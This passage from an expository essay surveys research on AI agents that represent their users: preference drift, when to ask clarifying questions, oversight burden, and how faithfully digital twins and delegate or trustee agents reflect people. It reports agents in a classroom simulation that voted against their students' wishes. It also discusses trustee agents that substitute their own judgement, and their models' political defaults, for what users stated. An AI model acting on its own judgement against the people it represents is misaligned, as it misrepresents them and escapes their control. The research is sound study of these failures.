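In CIRL, θ stays fixed throughout the game, but people's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey. After 17.5 percent of the experiences that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of these shifts may reflect inconsistent survey answers, but they suggest that parts of a profile can go out of date within two weeks.

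Users don't usually announce such changes. If Ana breaks her leg, she will probably tell her agent about the leg but not that she has stopped cycling to work. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has 400 test cases of this kind, including one almost identical to Ana's. Each contains an old statement, a later one that makes it obsolete without contradicting it, and a long stretch of unrelated conversation. The model is then given three requests. The first is a direct question about whether the user still cycles. The second takes the outdated fact for granted, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request, such as planning the week's commute, where a good answer has to take the leg into account.

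The table gives the percentage of correct responses, averaged over cases where the new statement concerns the same fact and cases where it affects a different one. LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMEM is Chao and colleagues' prototype.

| System | Direct question | Outdated premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
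| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Even the best model tested mostly went along with requests that assumed an outdated fact was still true, though it could usually tell that the fact was out of date when asked. LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5 percent of the requests with an outdated premise, but the answer was still wrong in 99 percent of those cases, so finding the information wasn't the main obstacle.

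When new information arrives, CUPMEM looks for older memories that the information undermines and marks them as stale or unresolved before anyone asks about them. This helped a weak model a lot with the first two kinds of request, but much less with ordinary requests, which are most of what a personal agent gets.

Some of the inferences in *STALE* are debatable. In one case, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the benchmark treats this as proof that the user has moved. The user could be on holiday, so an agent would do better to ask.

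*HorizonBench* tests whether models notice when a user's preferences change. Its 4,245 questions concern 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. One user enjoys Socratic discussion but wants direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive, and never says so. The model must choose among five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of them usually fits the old preference. The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8 percent, and ten scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing.

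Those scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that a panel of five models had got wrong without the history. Comparisons within the test are more informative than the scores themselves. When models erred on a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 29.2 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects are consistent but small, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in applying any preference from a long history, whether or not it has changed.

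In a follow-up, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, and neither did better than with the full history. Their accuracy rose by 22 and 11 points, respectively, when the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change. Better search is unlikely to produce the same gain. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event in 18.5 percent of cases, slightly less often than a random draw would have, because someone announcing a new job doesn't mention her taste in discussions.

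An agent could infer changes in preferences more boldly, but most experiences in the human study didn't shift people's preferences nearly enough to justify this. An agent that rewrote the profile after every event would often replace a correct entry with a wrong one. Asking the user is safer, provided the agent doesn't ask too often.

### When is a question worth asking?

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a calculation. The agent assigns a probability b(θ) to each thing the user might want, and u(θ, a) is how good action a would be if she wanted θ. If it acts now, the best it can expect is

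V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) u(θ, a)

For a possible question q, the agent estimates how likely each answer y is and what its probabilities would become after hearing it, written b_y. The value of the question is the expected improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the question q with the highest value of information, VoI(q), if that value exceeds c, the penalty for bothering the user. Otherwise it acts without asking.

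Suppose Ana's agent has to enter her view in the consultation and must decide whether her support depends on the drop-off. A right guess has a value of 10 and a wrong one has a value of −20. At 70 percent confidence, guessing has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If her answer would settle the matter, asking first leads to an outcome with a value of 10, so asking is better when the question's burden on Ana is less than 9 on the same scale. At 95 percent confidence, guessing has an expected value of 8.5, so asking is better only when that burden is less than 1.5.

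If the agent's confidence is p, the question here is worth 30 × (1 − p), where 30 is the difference in value between a right guess and a wrong one. That difference varies by task, so a fixed rule such as "ask below 90 percent" can't suit every task. If a right guess were worth 1 and a wrong one −1, the same question at 70 percent confidence would be worth only 0.6. In Ana's case, acting has a negative expected value below two-thirds confidence, so an agent below that level that couldn't reach her should enter nothing.

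The calculation depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. If the agent is 95 percent confident but right only 70 percent of the time, it will skip a question that carries a penalty of 2 and lose 7 on average by not asking.

Dong and colleagues tested their method with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, and it asked more questions when diagnosing a disease than when guessing an animal. It did less well when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini on the guessing and diagnosis tasks, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when the penalty was 0.05 per question. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0, presumably because the method overestimated how much its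 questions would help. The models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases.

The experiments supplied the candidate questions and applied the same penalty to each. In practice, the fifth interruption of an afternoon is more annoying than the first, and Ana gives up some privacy as well as time when she answers a question about her father's health. Dong and colleagues say that users should always be free to decline. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) combines the calculation with CIRL by subtracting a penalty for both parties' actions from the reward they share, so the user's effort in answering also lowers the agent's reward.

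The sum above also counts the answer's value for only one decision. Once Ana has explained how her father travels, the agent can use the answer when it later plans a dinner or a hospital visit, so the question is worth more than its value for the consultation alone. This supports Gwern's idea that an agent should ask most of its questions early.

### The price of attention

The cost c has to come from somewhere, and the same problem arises in judging an agent's overall performance. Wu and colleagues call their score, which sets an agent's value against its oversight burden, the Agentic Oversight Index, or AOI:

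AOI = U − λP

- U is the net value of the agent's work, tanh((V − C)/s). V is the value it delivers, C is its own running cost, such as computing, and s is a reference scale for the type of task. The tanh function keeps U between −1 and 1.
- P is the oversight burden relative to doing the task without an agent. It combines how often the user steps in, how long she spends, how hard her decisions are, and how much auditing and responsibility falls to her.
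- λ is a positive number that sets how much value to subtract for each unit of P.

Which of two agents scores higher can depend on λ. Suppose a cautious agent has U = 0.8 and P = 0.4, while a bolder one has U = 0.6 and P = 0.1. The cautious agent scores higher at λ = 0.5 (0.60 to 0.55), but the bolder one scores higher at λ = 1 (0.50 to 0.40).

Wu and colleagues don't say who should set λ. The company selling the agent is a poor choice. A high λ favours an agent that rarely interrupts, which makes the product more pleasant, but the user suffers most of the consequences of its mistakes. Ana is a much better choice, since the interruptions take up her time, and she could set a high λ for dentist's appointments and a low one for the consultation. But she notices every interruption and only some of the errors, so she may set it too high. The agent could help by occasionally showing her decisions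 it made without asking. Testers could also publish U and P separately, so that people could apply their own λ.

Some decisions shouldn't depend on λ. U can't fall below −1 however much damage an agent does, whereas P has no upper limit. At λ = 1, an agent that lost its user's savings without consulting her would score no worse than −1, while one that did its job almost perfectly but took three times the usual effort to supervise would score about −2. For severe or irreversible harms, a fixed rule that the agent must ask its user first is safer than a weight. An error in what Ana's agent submits would also affect her neighbours, so the council could reasonably require each resident to confirm the wording of her entry, even if she dislikes being interrupted.

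## What counts as faithful representation, and how close do agents come?

An agent can ask good questions, keep its profile of the user up to date and still misrepresent her. To test for this, evaluators have to choose a comparison, such as the agent's words with the words she would have used, its votes with hers, or her results with and without it.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue for comparing results in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They think the obvious test, whether the agent would write what its user would write in every situation, is both too strict and too weak.

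Requiring an agent to write what its user would have written is too strict, because much of what people write has no effect on the result. Ana might write "I'm all for it, so long as the bus still runs", and her agent might write "Resident supports the proposal on condition that bus services continue". The two messages share hardly any words, but they would have the same effect in a sensible consultation.

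The test is too weak because no agent is a perfect copy, and a small difference in wording can have a large effect. An agent could reproduce 95 percent of Ana's message but leave out the half-sentence about the bus. Errors also build up over several rounds. If the agent approves a draft that Ana would have objected to, the next draft may move further from her view, and the agent will then be commenting on a text that wouldn't exist if she had taken part herself.

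### Measuring the gap in outcomes

Jarrett and colleagues call their own measure representativity. It compares what people can expect when they take part themselves with what they can expect when agents replace some or all of them:

Representativity(π\*, π̃) = max over τ, Q of L( E[Q(ω)] under π\* and τ, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ and τ )

- π\* is how the real participants behave, and π̃ is the same group's behaviour with the agents substituted.
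- τ is a mechanism, meaning any procedure that turns what participants say into an outcome ω.
- Q is a payoff function, which gives the value of each outcome to each participant.
- E is the expected value, an average weighted by how likely each outcome is.
- L is some measure of the difference between the two results.

The maximum is the worst case over a chosen class of mechanisms and payoff functions. Despite the name, a low number is good, and 0 means the substitution doesn't change anyone's expected payoff.

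In a simplified case, a town is choosing whether to close Mill Street completely, close it only at weekends or change nothing. Ana prefers the weekend closure. The message she would write supports a closure on condition that the weekday buses keep running, which a full closure would prevent. One agent rewords her whole message but keeps the condition. Another repeats most of her words but leaves out the condition, so she appears to support full closure.

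| Outcome | Value to Ana | Chance if Ana speaks | Chance with the rewording agent | Chance with the agent that drops the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full closure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weekend closure | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| No change | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected value | | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Ana's own participation is worth 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.68 to her. The rewording agent has a gap of 0 and the other agent has a gap of 0.28, although in a word-by-word comparison the rewording agent would score low and the other would score high.

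One payoff function isn't enough in general, because different mixes of outcomes can have the same average payoff. An agent that ruled out full closure but raised the chance of no change to 0.55, leaving 0.45 for the weekend closure, would also give Ana exactly 0.68. A second payoff function that counted only the weekend closure would reveal the difference, since its chance has fallen by 0.15. One mechanism isn't enough either. If the council merely counted supporters and opponents, it would count both of Ana's possible messages the same way, and losing the condition would not reduce her payoff. An agent that has proved faithful in one kind of consultation may therefore fail in another.

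Agents' errors can also cancel out between people. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of a two-person team in which the error in the team's decision is the average of the two representatives' errors. If Ana's agent overstates her enthusiasm by as much as her neighbour's agent understates his, the decision comes out right even though both agents misrepresented their users. Testers can catch this by replacing one person at a time. In the same analysis, imperfect representatives can still leave the team better off when deciding without them takes enough effort, a benefit that representativity doesn't measure.

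Users may not like that this measure rates an agent as less faithful when it gets them a better result than they would have got themselves. Suppose an agent argued so well that Ana had a 0.8 chance of getting the weekend closure, with no change otherwise. Her expected value would rise to 0.82, which is a gap of 0.14 if L is the plain difference. Whether she should mind depends on whether she wants a delegate, which follows her expressed wishes, or a trustee, which uses its own judgement about her interests.

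Finding out which features of a message matter also takes experiments. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 6,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people divided a budget among four priorities, and randomly varied the agents' instructions. Agents ended up with budgets closer to what their people wanted when they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, and also when they spoke later. Telling an agent to be more analytical or more emotional made no significant difference. At least in that process, then, a fidelity test can ignore emotional tone but not length. If Ana's profile lists a preference for short answers and her agent therefore writes a short submission, she may lose influence even if every word of it is accurate.

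### The DeepMind experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea on records of 1,662 real debates with 2,290 participants. In each debate, three to five people in the United Kingdom considered a political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model trained as a mediator combined the opinions into a draft consensus statement. Each participant then critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it.

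The agents wrote only the critiques. For each participant, the agent received the question, the draft, the person's actual opinion on the question, and their opinions and critiques from other debates. That made the task much easier than guessing someone's view from scratch. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned two models to write these critiques, one with 1 billion weights and one with 30 billion, both tiny by the standards of late 2026. They tested the models on 330 episodes with people and questions not seen in training. In some runs they replaced one participant's critique with the model's, and in others everyone's, before the mediator revised the draft.

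The estimated payoffs fell significantly with the untuned models as stand-ins, but little or not at all with the fine-tuned ones. Past opinions and critiques helped the agents much more than demographic facts did, which fits what other researchers have since found about profiles.

One published example shows why such averages need caution. A participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model kept that worry, but the 1-billion-parameter version left it out and approved the draft with the comment that it "captures the nuances of the issue well". Ana's agent makes the same error when it leaves out the bus.

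The mediator made the agents look better in the runs that replaced only one person. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that it tends to disregard critiques that differ sharply from the rest, so a bad stand-in did limited damage to the statement. That is reassuring for the group but not for someone in Ana's position, because the mediator would also ignore her unusual objections if she made them in person. Her agent's gap, as defined, would be small because she would have had little influence even without the agent.

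No participant judged the revised statements in this experiment; a separate model with 1 billion weights estimated how much each person would agree with them. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest basis for calling something a representative, but they leave it to later work. They trained the models to predict people's words rather than match outcomes, and they tested one mechanism, although the definition is based on the worst case over many. They built the agents to test decision procedures in simulation and don't advocate replacing people with them.

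### Can a model predict one person's answers?

Most later work tests whether a model can answer as a particular person would, which is simpler than assessing the outcome. This is the test for digital twins, which are models built to answer this way. It covers less than representativity does, but an agent that can't predict Ana's view of a street closure is unlikely to argue for that view well.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is a newer version of the study of 1,052 Americans that produced the much-quoted score of 85 percent, rerun with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. For each person, the model had to pick the answers that person had given on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about politics, religion, family, work and trust in institutions. The percentages below are the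 unadjusted shares of answers that matched.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4 |
| Model with the person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3 |
| Model with a two-hour interview | 69.4 |
| Model with both | 72.8 |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5 |

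The best agents covered about two-thirds of the distance between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people's answers as well as people match their own when asked again, so they captured real information about individuals. The table also shows that a headline score of 85 percent sounds better than it is, because the most common answer alone would score about 75 percent after the same division by people's own consistency.

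Newer models have helped somewhat. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the original score for interview-based agents as 83 percent of people's own consistency, and the numbers in the table work out to 87 percent for newer models. The score for agents given only demographic facts rose from 74 to 76 percent. The comparison is rough because the two versions may not have been scored on the same questions.

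The interview can be shorter. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. This makes the method more practical for a personal agent, because most users would put up with twenty-five minutes of questions.

The agents did much worse at predicting what people do with money. The participants also played five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents with the fullest information missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Guessing the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The agents leaned towards the choice that earns the most, and interviews did not correct this. An agent that knows its user's opinions well may therefore still bargain or spend quite differently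 from her.

### The average answer is hard to beat

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test of how well digital twins represent individuals. They built the twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs, and gave the twins the same tasks.

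Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 when given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. So nearly all of the twins' accuracy came from general knowledge of how people answer, and the hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing beyond the demographic facts.

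The twins did improve the ordering of people. Across participants, their answers had an average correlation of about 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 would be none.) Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without any gain in accuracy. For example, two similar people might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model that predicts 3 for both is off by one each time. A twin model that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by one each time, but it puts the two people in the right order.

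Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins differed too little from one another, and their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. When their answers departed from the model's default, they relied on demographic stereotypes. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. They also reflected opinions that did not come from the twins' humans, such as greater comfort with algorithms that screen job applicants. Finally, the answers were too rational and too well informed. *Habermolt* (2026), a study of agents that deliberate for their users, also found signs of the model's own view of a topic appearing in place of the user's.

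Each of these could affect Ana. If the shared model expresses mild enthusiasm for car-free streets by default, an agent whose profile doesn't mention buses will probably do the same.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed four public datasets, including the one from Peng and colleagues, to see how much the language models had learned about individuals. Its baseline ignores the person and predicts the other participants' average answer to each question. This baseline beat the language models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

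They then split each person's answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view of this question + noise

The general tendency covers habits such as giving higher ratings than other people do on everything. Noise is whatever changes when people answer the same question again. People in one dataset had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could estimate how much each part contributes to the differences between people. Noise made up 38.8 percent and the general tendency 6.4 percent. The remaining 54.8 percent was the particular view, such as liking jazz but disliking cilantro. The model recovered only about a tenth of that, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent. So the model lacked or didn't use a lot of stable information about each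 person, and people's inconsistency wasn't the main reason the twins failed.

Fine-tuning on human answers made models worse at recovering people's particular views in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after training. In one dataset, the trained model's answers became almost as varied as real people's. Such variety is therefore not evidence that a model represents any individual faithfully, though it could easily be mistaken for such evidence. These results don't refute Gwern's plan to train a model on one person's writing, because the models Ahn and colleagues tested learned from many people's survey answers.

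Park and colleagues' results look much better than these. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since one study counts exact matches and the others measure distances on a scale. But the most likely explanation is that Park and colleagues' questions were closer to the information the model already had. Although they removed questions that duplicated the interview, the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The 19 studies by Peng and colleagues asked about things far removed from the twins' records.

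Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern inside a single dataset. The model recovered about a quarter of people's particular views on ten policy questions, and less than a hundredth on the other questions. But Peng and colleagues found that their twins did worse than usual on political outcomes. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the record contains something relevant to the question, which in Ana's case would be a remark about the bus.

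Reorganising the same information helps a little. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, sorted each person's survey answers into background, way of deciding and standards of evaluation. In a test on 100 people, this raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points over the raw transcript. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in a personality questionnaire as a given individual would, and compared the results with what would be expected of people in general. Many models had a low average error simply because they stayed close to the typical score, which misrepresents people who aren't typical.

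### Tests of groups

Some tests that use the phrase "digital twin" concern groups rather than individuals. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes one based on CIP's international surveys. The model receives some of a group's earlier answers and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question. A group might be urban American women aged 18 to 25. CIP compares the prediction with the group's real distribution of answers. It wants to know whether models are accurate, adjust when they learn more about a group, and do equally well for all groups. The framework was in a pilot stage when CIP described it, and the description gives no scores.

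This test is sensible for a council that wants to anticipate how residents will react, and it guards against models that treat every group as unanimous. But it can't show whether Ana's agent represents her faithfully. Suppose 70 percent of women her age in towns like hers support street closures. A model that predicts 70 percent gets a perfect score, even if it can't predict whether Ana is among the other 30 percent. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling a model's predictions so that everybody gets somebody else's leaves every group result exactly the same.

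### Predicting how someone reasons

A survey answer captures only a small part of a person. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) proposes measuring "representational accuracy", or how well a system captures the way a particular person turns facts and experiences into judgements. Companies that sell AI memory systems compete on recall, the ability to retrieve a stored fact. Gulaya argues that two people can know the same facts and draw opposite conclusions. For example, Ana and her neighbour may both know that the weekday bus carries nine passengers, but only one of them thinks this is a reason to keep it.

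The test used 14 historical autobiographies, by authors ranging from Saint Augustine to the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša. Gulaya split each book in half. A language model distilled the first half into a document of about 5,000 words on how the author tended to reason. Another model received this document or a different input, and predicted how the author would respond to situations in the second half. Five language models scored the predictions from 1 to 5 against what the author had actually written.

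The study tests individuals and compares the document with an unusually thorough set of baselines: no information, a full list of extracted facts, the raw text, four commercial memory systems and another author's document. For the nine authors the model knew least about, the document alone raised scores by 0.68 points over no information, and the document and facts together raised them by 0.89. The raw text raised them by 0.91 but was on average about 25 times as long as the document. Across authors, the right document raised scores by 0.35 points and a deliberately mismatched one lowered them by 0.25, so the content mattered. But a document from a randomly chosen other author still raised scores by 0.15, which suggests that a fair part of the gain does not depend on the individual.

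The scores are low. On Gulaya's scale, a 2 means the prediction was wrong, and a 3 means it had the right area but the wrong outcome. Those nine authors started at 2.0 or below, so even after the gain of 0.89 their average was under 3.

The scale also rewards guessing, because a refusal to predict scores 1, below a wrong prediction. With the matching document, the share of hedged answers fell from 41.2 percent to 0.4 percent, and some of the improvement must come from replacing refusals with guesses. Gulaya counts this as a success, and it may be one for a model answering questions about dead authors. But a personal agent can ask its user, so a confident wrong guess is worse than no guess. Gulaya also has a stake in the result as the developer of the software that writes these documents.

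### Thirty students and their agents

The studies so far test predictions about people who had no hand in shaping their agents. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a class in which Andy Hall, who teaches at Stanford's business school, had thirty undergraduates build agents and then watch them act. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing why. In class, each then told an agent about their political views however they liked. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, now old model, with each student's preferences in the prompt.

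The agents voted as their students had on 62 percent of the proposals, compared with 50 percent expected from a coin toss. Two agents got all ten right. One agent's student had asked it for the ten questions it predicted she would find hardest, and the other's had told it to argue with his answers. These look like good techniques, but two successes picked out afterwards are weak evidence for them. The coin toss is also a weak baseline, because if most of the class agreed on some proposals, always voting with the majority would beat 50 percent without any information about individual students. Hall and colleagues don't report how well that would have done. A student also couldn't learn much from her own agent's score, since coin tosses would get seven or more out of ten right about 17 percent of the time.

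The following week the agents entered a simulated legislature, where they voted on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens for trading votes. The students could watch but not step in. According to Hall and colleagues, one agent voted against every one of its student's preferences, made no deals and gave no clear reason. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. A third sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two. That student said this was the part of the run that best matched his wishes.

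The third agent shows why matching votes is too strict a test. A tally would count the sold vote as an error, although the student would have made the trade himself. The first two show that a good score on isolated votes isn't enough, because bargaining put the agents in situations that the earlier questions hadn't covered. Hall and colleagues concluded that an agent needs information about how much its user cares about each issue and what the user would never trade away, and that almost none of their agents had it. These observations come from one run of one simulation with made-up stakes, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

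### Can users tell whether an agent is faithful?

Jarrett and colleagues wanted human judgement to settle what counts as faithful representation, and Anthis and colleagues have since collected such judgements in an experiment. In it, 746 people each tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. They could join a discussion with four AI agents who played other people, have an agent interview them and speak in the discussion for them, or give their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Participants preferred having their own agent to the single model, and most preferred speaking for themselves to either. The agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness. People also changed their views more when they took part themselves, so an agent that keeps defending Ana's opening position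 may be defending a view she would have given up if she had joined the discussion.

Satisfaction differs from fidelity, though, and people may not be good judges of fidelity. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants chose between an agent that worked from their written instructions and one that worked from data on their choices. 82 percent picked the agent they expected to match their own decisions at least as well as the other. But those who picked the agent with written instructions were wrong on average, because the other agent matched their decisions better. Those who picked the agent with the data were right that it was better, but they greatly overestimated its advantage.

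If that holds for personal agents generally, asking Ana whether she feels well represented won't reveal much. A better check would be to have her decide some matters before she sees what the agent would do, as Hall's students did, and then compare how often the agent matches her decisions with how often a guess based on most people's choices does. The check would need far more than ten decisions, including some about things her profile doesn't mention.

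## Should the agent follow the user's wishes or the user's interests?

Suppose Ana turns against the closure because she is worried about her father's hips, and she asks her agent to tell the consultation that she opposes it. The town has published a traffic study that she hasn't opened. According to the study, cars would still be allowed to stop at any door to let people out, and there would be far fewer accidents on the way to school. The agent predicts from its records about her that she would favour the closure if she read the study. It can submit the view she expressed or the view it predicts she would hold after reading the study.

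Political theorists have long argued about the human version of this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes it as one between delegates, who follow their voters' expressed preferences, and trustees, who follow their own judgement. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, just after the city elected him to Parliament in 1774. A fellow member thought that voters' instructions should bind their representatives. Burke replied that voters' wishes deserve great weight, but that government is a matter of judgement, and that it made no sense to decide before the discussion or to leave the decision to people three hundred miles from the arguments. James Madison, whom theorists associate with the delegate, warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Bristol's voters seem to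 have wanted a delegate too. Burke went against their wishes on several issues and withdrew from the 1780 election, which he couldn't have won.

Burke's argument from distance is much weaker for Ana's agent, which can show her the study in a second. His idea of interests doesn't fit her case well either. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, observes that interests for Burke were objective and impersonal, so a wise member could identify them without asking anyone. Ana's interest in Mill Street depends partly on how she weighs her father's visits against the children's safety, which the agent can't learn from any study.

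Pitkin thinks both sides are partly right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that representatives must act in people's interest, but in a way that those people don't object to. They needn't wait for instructions, but serious and lasting conflict with the people they represent is a sign of failure. Ana would surely object if she found her name under a statement she had told her agent not to make. Harel and Malchai are more permissive in *Vox Populi Vox Dei*, arguing that seeing the world from someone's perspective often requires acting against that person's actual convictions. On their view, the agent could say that supporting the closure follows from Ana's own outlook, and that her opposition rests on a factual mistake.

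"Trustee" can therefore mean an agent that judges what would be good for Ana, an approach researchers have tried in simulation. It can also mean an agent that predicts what she would choose if she knew more, which researchers have proposed for company votes.

### Simulated trustees

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had GPT-4o write biographies of a hundred varied, fictional Americans. Four models, all now several generations old, then voted on fifteen policy proposals on each person's behalf. Ten of the proposals were contested, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration. Experts largely agree on the other five: limiting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, requiring vaccination for school, keeping tariffs low and fluoridating water. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every proposal, without a biography,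 and called this the model's default.

A model acting as a delegate simply predicted how the person would vote. A model acting as a trustee scored from 0 to 100 how good it would be for the person if the proposal passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One version used a short-term score S and a long-term score L for each outcome:

U = w·S + (1 − w)·L

Here w is the weight on the short term, and the trustee votes for the outcome with the higher U. One of the fictional voters, Maria, is a Republican manager at an arts organisation who cares for her elderly parents. Claude Sonnet gave her scores of 55 (short term) and 70 (long term) if universal healthcare passed, and 75 and 50 if it failed. At w = 0.8, U is 58 for passing and 70 for failing, so the trustee votes no. At w = 0.2, U is 67 for passing and 55 for failing, so it votes yes. The vote flips at w = 0.5.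 As a delegate, the same model predicted that Maria would vote no.

The other version scored six successive five-year periods and discounted the later ones:

U = u₀ + d·u₁ + d²·u₂ + … + d⁵·u₅

With d = 1, the last five years count as much as the first. With d = 0.5, they count one thirty-second as much.

Giving more weight to the long term moved the votes on the contested proposals towards the model's own default. The table shows the percentage of votes that matched that default.

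| Model | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59 to 92 percent on average. The defaults leaned liberal, so the shift mainly affected people who didn't. Agreement with the default rose from 19 to 62 percent among Republican profiles and fell from 92 to 86 percent among Democratic ones. Agreement rose from 54 to 76 percent for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 percent for those earning over $100,000.

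By the study's standard, most trustees did better on topics where experts agree. Average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100, and Republican profiles' agreement with the experts across the five topics rose from 68 to 87 percent. But the models' defaults matched the experts on nearly all of these proposals. A trustee that simply drifted towards its default would have shown the same improvement, so the apparent benefit may be the same bias, in cases where the model's default is right.

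Fulay and colleagues also ran every proposal with its wording reversed. The drift mostly remained in the two larger models, so it wasn't just a tendency to agree with whatever was proposed. GPT-4o mini did seem to have that tendency. Its long-term trustee voted to raise tariffs in 97 percent of cases and, when the wording was reversed, to keep them low in 100 percent. The researchers suspect that this model was too weak to produce stable scores. That isn't very reassuring about stronger models, because the larger ones generally showed bigger gaps between delegate and trustee.

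Something other than political bias may explain some of the movement. Another fictional Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and helps support her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o judged that a universal pension would be much better for her than none, which seems correct. As a delegate, it predicted that she would vote no because she believes in self-reliance. People often vote for what they think is right rather than what pays them, but scores for personal benefit leave little room for such beliefs. Financial benefit explains the pension vote better than it explains the jump on immigration. Because Margaret is fictional, nobody can ask her whether she would have approved of the trustee's vote.

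The drift gives Ana reason to distrust her agent's predictions that she would come to share the model's views. If the model inside her agent favours car-free streets by default, the agent would probably predict that reading the study would change her mind, whether or not it would.

### Voting as a better-informed investor would

People who invest through mutual funds own shares in hundreds of companies, but the fund managers usually cast the shareholder votes. Some managers now let investors choose a voting policy from a short menu, but only 2 percent of those eligible took part in a pilot by Vanguard, one of the largest fund managers. Another proposal is an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors who deliberate and write guidelines. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes giving every investor an AI proxy.

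The proxy would learn from questions and open-ended answers, then estimate the probability that its investor would approve each proposal. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by each investor's share of the fund. Someone who holds 1 percent of the fund and is 70 percent likely to approve would add 0.7 percentage points of support. The proxy would report each vote with its reasons, and the investor could correct it.

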